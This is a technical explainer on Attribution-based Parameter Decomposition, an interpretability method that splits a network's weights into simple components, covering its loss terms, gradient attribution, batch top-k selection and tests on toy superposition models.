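Sharkey first answered that one does want few components overall, and that averaging the training steps over many inputs should favour sharing. Filan couldn't see where the pressure to share would come from, since training would improve components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on the other. Sharkey then described two components that both partly represent the same feature. One will usually have a slightly larger attribution, so APD selects it and trains it on that input, which makes it more likely to be selected next time. Sharkey accepted Filan's summary that if the network uses the same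 machinery on both inputs, training pushes the components towards that machinery and so towards each other.

That account seems to assume that the network has a true decomposition for training to find. Sharkey was undecided about whether one exists. He thought that even for a network designed by hand, the designer's own description might be the best one only because it is the shortest.

A firmer reason for sharing is that the components must sum to the target's weights. If components 1 and 2 each held a full copy of one mechanism, the sum would contain it twice, and some other component would have to cancel the extra copy. Switching off only that component would change the output, so it could not count as inactive under the strict definition.

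Another example from the same conversation shows the effect of counting per input. Suppose a network has three layers with matrices of rank 10, and half of each matrix is used for one half of the data and the rest for the other half. (Sharkey gave the example without ranks.) If each layer is a component, every input uses three components with a total rank of 30. If each layer is split into its two halves, there are six components, but each input still uses only three, with a total rank of 15. At $\alpha=8$ that saves 120 bits per input. Over the whole network, the split leaves the total rank at 30 and doubles the number of components, so a method that counted only totals would not favor it.

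Filan also asked whether description length should determine how many components APD has, just as it determines which degree of polynomial to use in curve fitting.

Sharkey replied that when some quantities are continuous, one has to fix a few of them before minimising the rest. In APD, one can fix the output error and the level of simplicity, then find the smallest number of components that suffices. If the allowed error is very small, fewer components can be ablated, even in a perfect decomposition. Simplicity is continuous too, because APD replaces rank with a smooth approximation.

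Filan thought one could do better by measuring the terms of the loss in bits. A squared error can often be read as a likelihood and converted into bits, and one could estimate how many bits the weights need by rounding them and measuring how much the network's performance drops. Sharkey agreed that it should be possible to find a satisfactory set of best trade-offs, though perhaps not a single optimum. Bushnaq and colleagues later used a similar argument, about how precisely one must store a piece of the weights, to justify an extra penalty on pieces that are used often, but they still tuned the strength of that penalty by hand. For APD, the description length principle gives the form of the loss but doesn't determine its coefficients.

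### A smooth substitute for rank

Gradient descent can't minimise rank directly. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.001 has rank two until the smaller value reaches exactly zero, so the gradient gives no direction in which to move. The count of nonzero attributions has the same problem, which APD avoids by fixing in advance how many components to select.

For rank, Braun and colleagues use the Schatten norm. If $M$ has singular values $\lambda_m$, its Schatten norm is

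$$\|M\|_p=\Big(\sum_m|\lambda_m|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with $p$ at most 1. (For $p$ below 1 it is technically a quasi-norm.) The loss uses the sum inside the bracket, $\sum_m|\lambda_m|^p$. As $p$ approaches zero, every nonzero singular value contributes about 1, and the sum approaches the rank.

A matrix with singular values (1, 1) and one with singular values (1.414, 0) are equally large as measured by the sum of their squared singular values, which is 2 for both, but the first has rank two and the second has rank one.

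| $p$ | Cost of (1, 1) | Cost of (1.414, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| near 0 | 2 | 1 |

At $p=0.9$ the penalty already clearly favours the rank-one matrix, but it is still a loose approximation to rank. A singular value of 0.01 adds 1 to the rank but only 0.016 to the penalty. The penalty also depends on size, since halving all of a component's singular values lowers it by 46% and leaves the rank unchanged. Minimising the penalty therefore encourages shrinkage, where components are smaller than the weights they represent.

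Computing the norm as defined would take a singular value decomposition for every component in every weight matrix at every training step. With 100 components and two matrices, that means 200 decompositions per step. Braun and colleagues avoid this by storing each component in factorised form, as a sum of columns times rows:

$$P_{c,l}=\sum_m U_{c,l,m}V_{c,l,m}^\top .$$

They then put the length of the column times the length of the row in place of each singular value, so that the penalty on component $c$ is

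$$\sum_{l}\sum_{m}\big(\|U_{c,l,m}\|\,\|V_{c,l,m}\|\big)^p .$$

The simplicity loss sums these penalties over the components selected for the input. The mathematics comes from low-rank optimisation. *A novel variational form of the Schatten-p quasi-norm* (Giampouras et al., 2020) derives a form of the quasi-norm for any $p$ between 0 and 1 that depends only on the columns of the two factors.

These products need not equal the singular values at the start of training, but minimising the loss moves them toward those values. For example, the earlier matrix $W$, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), has singular values 4 and 2. If it is stored as its two columns, each piece has length $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, and the penalty at $p=0.9$ is 5.64. If it is stored as its singular value decomposition, the penalty is 5.35. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the penalty by rearranging the pieces without changing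 their sum.

This doesn't force the components themselves to follow the singular value decomposition, because the rearrangement happens inside a component and the data determine what belongs in it. Suppose only one of the two inputs to $W$ is nonzero at a time. A component that holds all of $W$ has a penalty of at least 5.35 on every input. If each column is its own component, only one is in use at a time, and the penalty falls to 2.82.

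### The bias towards single layers

The rank of a matrix doesn't depend on which neurons the matrix uses. For example, a matrix that copies ten numbers has the same rank as one that rotates them. But APD adds up the ranks of the separate weight matrices, so the total depends on how a computation is spread over layers.

Suppose a mechanism uses ten neurons in one layer, all reading from one direction of the residual stream and writing to one direction. The mechanism has rank one in each of the layer's input and output matrices, for a total rank of two. If five of the neurons are moved to the next layer and keep the same directions, the residual stream still adds up the same contributions and the network computes the same function, provided nothing else interferes. But the mechanism now has rank one in each of four matrices, so its total rank is four, and at $\alpha=8$ describing it takes 16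 more bits whenever it is active. The Schatten norm reduces this difference but still penalizes the two-layer version more, by 46% at $p=0.9$ if the weights are of equal size.

The target model's weights are fixed, but training can assign them to the wrong components. Braun and colleagues saw a possible case of this in a network with neurons in two layers, whose weights they had set by hand to compute four functions. In the decomposition they show, which they picked from many runs, two of the four components were each missing their output weights in one layer, and other components seemed to contain those weights instead.

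All the neurons in that network write to the same output number, so such a transfer adds little to the penalty. At $p=0.9$, a weight of 0.1 that is alone in a matrix adds about 0.126 to its component's penalty. If it joins a component whose output weights in that layer already have length 1, it adds only about 0.0045, because the rank stays at one. Braun and colleagues name the simplicity loss as one possible cause. The other is that APD was hard to train on a hand-built network, and a single selected run isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

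"Interpretability in Parameter Space" favours a measure of simplicity that stays the same however a computation is laid out, and tentatively suggests some variant of the local learning coefficient. This quantity comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many different weights give the same behaviour. It describes the region of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the trained loss. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and $w_2$ has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. Weights that don't affect the loss add nothing to $\lambda$, and its definition doesn't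 involve layers or ranks.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues refined the coefficient in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) so that it can be measured for a chosen part of a network, such as one attention head, on a chosen kind of data. On code, for example, they found that disturbing the heads that continue repeated patterns affected the loss much more than disturbing certain first-layer heads that handle common short phrases. APD would need a further variant because its components can overlap in every weight, whereas an attention head has its own weights.

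The local learning coefficient is also more closely connected to description length than rank is. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends the minimum description length principle to neural networks and proves that there is a code whose excess length, for large amounts of data, depends on the coefficient. This result concerns describing data with a whole model and doesn't yet provide a penalty for training components. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues still relied on rank, together with the penalty on frequent use, and called finding a principled measure of a component's simplicity an open problem.

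## Choosing active components by gradient attribution

APD trains components so that each input needs only a few of them, which requires identifying the components that matter on that input. An exact answer would require running the network once for every combination of ablations, which is infeasible even with 100 components. Ablating one component at a time takes far fewer runs, but the total is still large. In one of the 2025 experiments, training took 40,000 steps with 2,048 inputs each and used 130 components, so one-by-one ablation would have added more than ten billion runs.

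Braun and colleagues estimate the effect of each ablation from gradients instead. A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass then works back through the layers from one output number to compute the derivative of that output with respect to every weight at once.

### The attribution formula

Ablating component $c$ completely changes the weights from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^*-P_c$. If output number $o$ changed along a straight line as the weights changed, its new value would be

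$$f_o(x\mid\theta^*-P_c)\approx f_o(x\mid\theta^*)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f_o(x\mid\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}P_{c,i}.$$

This is a first-order estimate, because it uses the slope at the current weights and ignores any curvature. The sum multiplies each weight's derivative by the share of that weight that the component holds. The attribution combines these estimated changes over all $d$ outputs by taking their root mean square:

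$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f_o(x\mid\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}P_{c,i}\right)^2}.$$

Squaring before averaging stops changes in different outputs from cancelling. In a network with two outputs, a component that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 scores 1, whereas adding the changes would give 0. Squaring also means that APD needs a separate backward pass for each output, which takes a lot of compute in networks with many outputs.

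Take a linear layer with two inputs, two outputs and the weights

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and let each column be one component. The derivative of an output with respect to a weight in its row is the input that the weight multiplies. On the input (1, 0), the first component's estimated effects on the two outputs are $1\times1=1$ and 0, so its attribution is $\sqrt{(1^2+0^2)/2}\approx0.71$. The second component's only nonzero weight multiplies an input of 0, so its attribution is 0. Ablating it would indeed change nothing.

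The estimate is exact here because the output is linear in the weights. With two layers, it can already be wrong. If the output is $w_2w_1x$ and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $x$ are all 1, a component that holds both weights gets an attribution of 2, one for each weight, but ablating it only lowers the output from 1 to 0. A component that holds just $w_2$ gets the correct value of 1. The formula can therefore overrate components that span several layers. APD uses only the ranking of the attributions, so this matters when such a component is ranked against one that spans fewer layers.

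### One training step

Each step uses a batch of inputs and runs in this order:

1. APD runs the target model on the batch and records its outputs.
2. It runs one backward pass per output dimension to get the derivatives with respect to the target model's weights.
3. It combines these derivatives with the current components to compute an attribution for every component on every input.
4. Batch top-k keeps the largest attributions in the whole batch. The corresponding components get $s_c(x)=1$ and the rest get 0.
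5. In the sparse forward pass, the network runs again on each input, this time with the weights $\kappa(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)P_c$.
6. The minimality loss measures how far the sparse outputs are from the target model's outputs.
7. APD adds the faithfulness and simplicity losses and adjusts the components by gradient descent. The target model's weights stay fixed.

For the smallest network they tested, with five features in two dimensions, Braun and colleagues took the derivatives in the second step from the APD model (the network whose weights are the sum of the components) instead of the target model. This helped in that network but not in the others.

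The same linear layer shows how repeated steps sort weights into components. Suppose training has reached

$$P_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The components already add up to $W$, but each holds a little of the other's column. On the input (1, 0), their attributions are 0.64 and 0.07. If APD keeps only $P_1$, the first output is 0.9 where the target model gives 1, so the minimality loss raises the 0.9. The two top left entries now add up to more than 1, so the faithfulness loss pulls both down. The minimality loss pushes $P_1$'s entry back up whenever this kind of input appears, but nothing does the same for $P_2$'s entry, so over many steps they move towards 1 and 0. In the same way, $P_2$ has the larger attribution on the input (0, 1), so its 1.7 rises towards 2 and the 0.3 in $P_1$ shrinks. The simplicity loss also pushes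 the 0.3 down whenever $P_1$ is active, because that entry makes $P_1$ rank 2.

This sorting depends on choosing the right component at the start. The minimality and simplicity losses train only the selected components, and the others receive a gradient only from the faithfulness loss. If APD wrongly leaves out a component on some input, training on that input doesn't test whether the component would have done better.

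### Sharing a budget across the batch

Selecting a fixed number of components for every input would be too rigid. In the network with five features, each feature is present with probability 0.05, so about 77% of inputs contain no features, and selecting even one component for those inputs would be too many.

Batch top-k comes from work on sparse autoencoders. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the usual rule, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each sample, with one that keeps the $n\times k$ largest over a batch of $n$ samples. On activations from the language model GPT-2 Small, the number of active directions per sample then ranged from one to more than 80. Most of the samples with very few active directions were the marker at the start of a text, which carries little information.

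APD applies the same rule to attributions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, writes the autoencoder rule as a choice of the set of $Bk$ pairs with the largest total activation, where $B$ is the batch size. With attributions in place of activations, this becomes

$$\mathcal I=\underset{|\mathcal S|=Bk}{\arg\max}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal S}A_c(x_b),$$

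where each pair $(b,c)$ stands for component $c$ on input $b$. The component is active on that input if the pair is in $\mathcal I$. For the linear layer above, with its two columns as components, a batch of three inputs and $k=1$ gives three places to fill:

| Input | Attribution of column 1 | Attribution of column 2 | Components kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | column 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | none |
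| (0.8, 0.9) | 0.57 | 1.27 | both |

A limit of one per input would have wasted a component on the second input and dropped one that the third input needs.

$k$ doesn't have to be a whole number. Braun and colleagues set it to 0.211 for the five-feature network, which gives 432 active components in a batch of 2,048 inputs. For the networks that compute 100 functions, they set it to 1.28, which gives 2,621 active components per batch, although an average input contains only one active feature.

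One drawback of the rule is that whether a component counts as active on an input depends partly on the other inputs in the batch. If the second input in the table were (0.1, 0), column 1 would score 0.07 on it, and the rule would select the three larger attributions instead. The network would then run on that input with no components, even though it needs one. The resulting error would be small because the output is small. Bussmann and colleagues avoid this dependence on the batch after training by switching to a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest positive activation kept in each of several batches.

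### The full loss

The minimality loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}(x)=D\big(f(x\mid\theta^*),\,f(x\mid\kappa(x))\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two outputs. It can be the mean squared error or, for networks that output probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Despite its name, this loss doesn't count components. The setting $k$ fixes their average number in advance, and the loss penalizes the errors that remain with that many. If the error is small at a small $k$, few components are enough.

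With the components stored as columns times rows, as before, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\theta^*_i-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_{c,i}\Big)^2+\beta\,D\big(f(x\mid\theta^*),f(x\mid\kappa(x))\big)+\alpha\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}\big(\|U_{c,l,m}\|\,\|V_{c,l,m}\|\big)^p.$$

In the description-length argument, $\beta$ stood for the bits needed to name an active component. Here it sets the price of an error in the output, so the coding argument gives no guidance on its value. Braun and colleagues tuned the coefficients separately for each network:

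| Network | Faithfulness | Minimality ($\beta$) | Simplicity ($\alpha$) | Hidden activations | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | none | 0.211 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1 | 10 | 20 | none | 1 |
| 100 functions, one layer of 50 neurons | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 100 functions, two layers of 25 neurons | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Four functions, weights set by hand | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | none | 0.2217 |

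### Matching hidden activations

The fourth coefficient weights an extra loss term that Braun and colleagues used in two of the networks. This term trains the sparse forward pass to reproduce some of the target model's hidden activations as well as its outputs.

They added the extra term because the selected components might produce the right output by a different computation, and imperfect attributions may fail to prevent this. For example, the earlier neuron has the same final output with weights (1, 2) as with (2, 1). On an input of 1, its ReLU outputs 1 with the first pair and 2 with the second, so matching the ReLU's output as well as the final output distinguishes the two. The extra term can also make deeper networks easier to train, since the components can learn to match the target model layer by layer.

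But matching the hidden activations everywhere would train the components to copy noise. In a network with superposition, the mechanisms that an input doesn't need still disturb the numbers that enter each ReLU. Say a neuron has a bias of −0.3 and unused mechanisms add 0.2. The ReLU receives −0.1 and outputs 0. In the sparse forward pass those mechanisms are absent, so the ReLU receives −0.3 and still outputs 0, and the rest of the network is unaffected. A loss that compared the numbers before the ReLU would still include an error of 0.2, and the selected components could reduce it only by taking on pieces of unrelated mechanisms.

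Braun and colleagues therefore matched the activations after the ReLU. This removes the interference only where the ReLU outputs zero. If a neuron is already on, the interference passes through and the loss trains the components to reproduce it. Braun and colleagues call finding a principled balance an open problem.

### Where the gradient misleads

Gradient attribution estimates the effect of ablating a component from the slope at the current weights, but ablation moves the component's weights to zero. The estimate can be badly wrong when a function is flat at the current weights and steep elsewhere. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends. Suppose a network outputs $\sigma(wx)$ with $w=6$ and $x=1$, and one component holds the whole weight. The output is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025, so the attribution is $6\times0.0025\approx0.015$. Full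 ablation lowers the output to $\sigma(0)=0.5$, a change of 0.50, so the estimate is too small by a factor of more than 30. With $w=1$, the estimate is 0.20 and the true change is 0.23, which is close enough for most purposes.

ReLU networks have a version of this problem too. If one component sends 2 to a neuron and another sends −3, the neuron receives −1 and outputs 0. The slope there is also 0, so both components get an attribution of 0, but removing the second would raise the output to 2. An attribution of 0 is correct for a component if the neuron would stay off without it, but wrong if the component is keeping the neuron off.

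In language models, the main concern is attention. An attention head scores each position in the text by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from the position being scored. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When one score is much larger than the rest, its weight is close to 1 and small changes in the scores barely affect it. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that if only one key varies, the softmax is a sigmoid of that key's dot product with the query, so the calculation above applies directly. The parameters that make a head attend almost entirely to one position can therefore get tiny gradients.

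Kramár and colleagues studied gradient estimates for activations, not for weights. The exact method, activation patching, replaces one activation with its value on a different prompt and measures how the output changes. Each replacement takes a separate forward pass, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass.

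Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects in the model Pythia-12B and found that the estimates ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Replacing these queries and keys often changed the attention weights a lot, which suggests saturation. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This removed many of the errors and added less compute than two forward passes.

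A second kind of failure can occur when an activation affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. If they are 10 and −9, the true total is 1, but overestimating the size of the second by 10% gives an estimate of 0.1. AtP\* addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires a backward pass for every layer.

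Even so, Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching located the important activations with less computation than any alternative they tested except AtP\*, and AtP\* still missed only a small minority of them on the cleanest prompts. This is good evidence for gradients as a quick first filter, but weaker evidence for APD, for two reasons. First, they recommend checking the top candidates by real patching, so an overrated activation wastes only a little computation, whereas in APD an overrated component may displace one that should be active. Second, they expect gradients to work best for small parts such as single neurons and are less sure about whole layers, and an APD component can change weights in every layer at once.

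### The dispute over whether gradients suffice

Readers raised the same issue when Apollo Research announced APD on a forum. One had considered building something similar but doubted that gradients were accurate enough, and asked whether anyone had compared them with the results of switching components on and off, ideally on real-world data. The researchers replied that in earlier versions they had ablated components one by one, mostly on the network with hand-set weights, and "didn't notice much of a difference". They agreed that plain gradients probably wouldn't be enough for larger networks or other architectures.

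Another reader reported that, in their experience, gradient estimates had been almost identical to ablation results, especially with integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the ablated weights and the full ones. For the sigmoid above, five evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.498, which matches the true change to three decimal places. For APD, though, each component would need its own set of points, which gives up much of the saving in computation. The reply was that plain gradients still fail predictably when a softmax is saturated, and that it seems backwards to ignore what a network has learned to do reliably. Nobody in the exchange could say how often this happens in current language models, but the results on Pythia-12B suggest that it is common enough to matter for queries and keys.

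The paper's comparison with one-by-one ablation is weak support for gradients. The hand-built network has no softmax and no neurons shared between functions, which are the features most likely to cause problems. One-by-one ablation is also a poor standard to compare against. In the earlier example, where the network caps the sum of two components at 1, both gradients are zero and removing either component alone changes nothing. The two methods agree, but neither detects that removing both components would lower the output from 1 to 0.

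Five months after the APD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues criticized attributions more harshly in their paper on stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). If the attributions are wrong, APD selects the wrong components and then trains them to reproduce the network's output. Random errors might average out over many batches, but systematic errors consistently push training in the wrong direction.

A small example shows how this could happen. Let a network output $\sigma(6x_1)+0.05x_2$, with component $a$ holding the 6 and component $b$ holding the 0.05. On the input (1, 1), their attributions are 0.015 and 0.05. If only one can be active, APD selects $b$, although ablating $a$ would change the output ten times as much. The sparse output is then 0.55 instead of 1.05. To reduce this error, the minimality loss adds some of the weight inside the sigmoid to $b$, and the faithfulness loss reduces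 $a$'s share by the same amount. This also raises $b$'s attribution, making APD more likely to select it again. Inputs with $x_2=0$ counteract this, because at first only $a$ has a nonzero attribution on them.

The argument is convincing about what can go wrong, but it isn't evidence of how much did go wrong in the 2025 experiments, whose networks had ReLUs and no attention. SPD gave better results on the same networks, but it replaced attributions with learned estimates of importance and also dropped top-k selection and the simplicity penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that all three changes may help explain why SPD is more robust. Top-k selection could plausibly cause problems by itself, because when two components have nearly equal attributions, a tiny change in a component can switch which of the two is active and make the sparse output jump.

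### Penalizing attributions directly

APD's original version had no top-k selection. It penalized the attributions themselves, using a power $p_1$ of at most 1 in place of the count of active components:

$$\mathcal L^{L_p}_{\text{minimality}}(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}|A_c(x)|^{p_1},$$

$$\mathcal L^{L_p}_{\text{simplicity}}(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}|A_c(x)|^{p_1}\sum_{l,m}\big(\|U_{c,l,m}\|\,\|V_{c,l,m}\|\big)^{p_2}.$$

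The second power, $p_2$, corresponds to $p$ in the Schatten norm. A power below 1 penalizes an effect less when it is concentrated in one component than when it is spread out. At $p_1=0.5$, one attribution of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two of 0.5 give a total of 1.41. The faithfulness loss prevents the components from shrinking to zero.

This version is closer to the description-length formula and doesn't require choosing $k$ in advance. It resembles older sparse autoencoders, which penalize the size of activations, while the top-k version resembles newer ones, which keep a fixed number of activations. Sharkey proposed the switch to top-k. Braun and colleagues report that the penalty version worked less well in early trials. They don't know why, and they didn't explore that version thoroughly.

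One possible reason is that these losses include no sparse forward pass. In the top-k version, a bad selection at least produces a wrong output, which raises the minimality loss. With the penalty alone, the component behind the saturated sigmoid would look nearly inactive and add almost nothing to the penalty, and there would be no sparse forward pass to show that the output depends on it. But the networks in the 2025 paper contain no sigmoids or softmaxes, so this may not be what went wrong in those trials.

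## Test on features stored in superposition

To check whether APD finds the right components, one must already know what they are. Braun and colleagues therefore first tested it on the toy model of superposition, a network that researchers had already studied closely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues built this network for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions.

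The model squeezes a list of features through a bottleneck and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

The input $x$ has one number for each feature. The matrix $W$ has one column for each feature and one row for each dimension of the bottleneck, so five features in two dimensions give a 2-by-5 matrix. Multiplying $x$ by $W$ adds up the columns, each weighted by the strength of its feature. Multiplying the result by $W^\top$ (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) takes the dot product of that sum with each column of $W$. The model then adds a bias to each dot product and applies a ReLU. It is trained to reproduce its input as closely as possible.

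Each feature is usually 0 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues found that how a network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how rare the features are. When the features were common, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In the APD test, each feature is absent 95% of the time, and about 90% of the inputs that contain any features contain exactly one.

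### Why single columns are the right components

Let $W_c$ be column $c$ of the matrix, and let $Z^{(c)}$ be a matrix of the same shape with $W_c$ in column $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Braun and colleagues call these matrices reasonable candidates for the model's true mechanisms because they do well on all three criteria.

They are faithful, since adding them puts every column back in its place. They are also simple. Each one is an outer product,

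$$Z^{(c)}=W_c\,e_c^\top,$$

where $e_c$ is a list with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is one.

To show minimality, suppose only feature $c$ is present. Then $Wx=x_cW_c$, so the other columns of $W$ contribute nothing to the bottleneck. $W^\top$ does use them to compute the outputs for the absent features, but those outputs should be zero. Removing the other columns makes these outputs zero automatically, which matches the full model as long as its bias and ReLU remove the interference. One component is therefore enough for an input with one feature.

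Neither merging nor splitting the columns would give a shorter description. Merging two columns that point in different directions would produce a matrix of rank two. With five components and 8 bits per attribution, this would shorten the description only if each column were active on more than 87% of the inputs that activate the other. Because the features are independent, the figure here is about 5%. Splitting a column into its two entries would not help either, because the two pieces would always be active together.

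Strictly speaking, each mechanism also includes one entry of the bias, though APD doesn't decompose biases.

### The pentagon worked through

Suppose the five columns have equal length $\ell$ and are 72 degrees apart, and all five biases equal $b$. If one feature is present at strength 1, its own output before the ReLU is $\ell^2+b$, and the output for each neighbouring feature is $\ell^2\cos72^\circ+b$. The first should be 1, and the second should be no greater than 0. The smallest bias that achieves both satisfies

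$$\ell^2+b=1,\qquad \ell^2\cos72^\circ+b=0,$$

which gives $\ell^2=1/(1-0.309)=1.447$ and $b=-0.447$. The longer columns make up for what the bias takes away from the feature itself.

The table compares the full matrix with the single column $Z^{(1)}$ when feature 1 is present at strength 1.

| Output | Full matrix, before ReLU | Column 1 only, before ReLU | Both, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 | 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 | 1 |
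| Features 2 and 5 (72° away) | 0.447 − 0.447 = 0 | 0 − 0.447 = −0.447 | 0 |
| Features 3 and 4 (144° away) | −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618 | 0 − 0.447 = −0.447 | 0 |

The numbers before the ReLU differ, but the outputs are identical. The four unused columns even meet the strict definition of inactivity on this input, because one can switch them off in any order and by any amount without changing the output. Scaling column 2 by any factor $m$ between 0 and 1 makes its output before the ReLU $0.447m-0.447$, which is never positive. The same is true of column 5, while columns 3 and 4 only make their outputs more negative.

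A trained network doesn't cancel interference this completely, because doing so damages weaker features. With these numbers, a feature at strength 0.5 comes out at 0.28, and a feature below 0.31 disappears. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when every input contains one feature with a random strength between 0 and 1. It proves that a regular pentagon whose vectors have squared length 1.370 and whose biases are −0.282 is a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. The formula gives this pentagon an average squared error of 0.016, half that of the pentagon that cancels interference completely.

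Because the bias is smaller, a feature stronger than about 0.67 interferes with its two neighbours, raising their outputs above zero, up to 0.14 at full strength. A single column doesn't reproduce these outputs, so single columns are only approximately sufficient in a trained network.

Inputs with several active features cause larger discrepancies. In the first pentagon, suppose features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1. Their columns are 144 degrees apart, so each feature suppresses the other and both outputs are 0. Feature 2 lies between them and receives interference from both, so its output is $0.447+0.447-0.447=0.447$, although it is absent. APD has to reproduce this error. Columns 1 and 3 alone give 0 for every feature, so column 2 is also needed. About 1% of the inputs in the APD test contain exactly two features that aren't neighbours, though the false output appears only if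 their strengths add up to more than 1.

### How closely the components matched

Braun and colleagues ran APD on two versions of the model, one with 5 features in 2 dimensions and one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. In both, the learned components closely matched the columns of $W$. They checked this with two measures, both of which start by finding the component that best matches each column.

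The mean max cosine similarity compares directions. If $P_{c,:,j}$ is column $j$ of component $c$, and the matrix has $m_2$ columns,

$$\text{MMCS}=\frac1{m_2}\sum_{j=1}^{m_2}\max_c\frac{P_{c,:,j}\cdot W_{:,j}}{\|P_{c,:,j}\|\,\|W_{:,j}\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that for every column $j$ of the target model, column $j$ of some component points in the same direction.

The mean L2 ratio compares lengths. It takes the component $c(j)$ that won the comparison for column $j$ and divides the length of its column by the length of the target's:

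$$\text{ML2R}=\frac1{m_2}\sum_{j=1}^{m_2}\frac{\|P_{c(j),:,j}\|}{\|W_{:,j}\|}.$$

Bushnaq and colleagues later used the same measures for SPD, on newly trained models of the same two sizes.

| Model | Method | Mean max cosine similarity | Mean L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
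| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the directions almost exactly. A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 3.6 degrees, and 0.996 to about 5 degrees. Fairly high scores are easy to get in two dimensions, where five random directions would average about 0.79, but APD scored far above that.

Neither measure tests whether the components are separate. Leaving $W$ whole, as a single component, would score a perfect 1 on both, because they are computed only from column $j$ of the winning component. The evidence for separation comes from plots of the smaller model's components, each of which has one large column.

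The smaller model was also harder to decompose, and was the only one for which Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions from the sum of the current components instead of the target's weights. This change can only make a difference before the components add up to the target's weights, $W$.

They attribute this brittleness to the strong interference in two dimensions. Sharkey similarly told Filan that vectors in a plane have trouble moving past one another during gradient descent, whereas in more dimensions they can go around. The original model has the same problem, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each two-dimensional network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. Sharkey said the 40-feature model was easier to get right than the small one, but still "pretty hard".

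### Why the components came out too short

The length ratios correspond to shrinkage of 11% in the smaller model and 6.5% in the larger one. The effect on the output is larger because the model uses each column twice, once on the way into the bottleneck and once on the way out. A component with 0.893 of the correct length therefore returns only $0.893^2\approx0.80$ of the correct signal. In the pentagon that Chen and colleagues describe, a feature at full strength would come out at 0.81 instead of 1.09 if its component ran alone.

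Braun and colleagues found that the components still add up to $W$, so the missing part of each column must be in other components.

Their main suspect is the conflict between the minimality loss, which wants the selected components to reproduce the output, and the penalty on rank. Sparse autoencoders that penalize the size of their activations shrink them for a similar reason. Suppose a component has a fraction $a$ of its correct length, and the loss is

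$$(1-a)^2+0.2a.$$

At $a=1$ the squared error is flat, so shortening the component slightly barely increases it, while the penalty falls at a constant rate. The total loss is smallest at $a=0.9$. Any penalty on size shortens the component, however small the penalty's coefficient.

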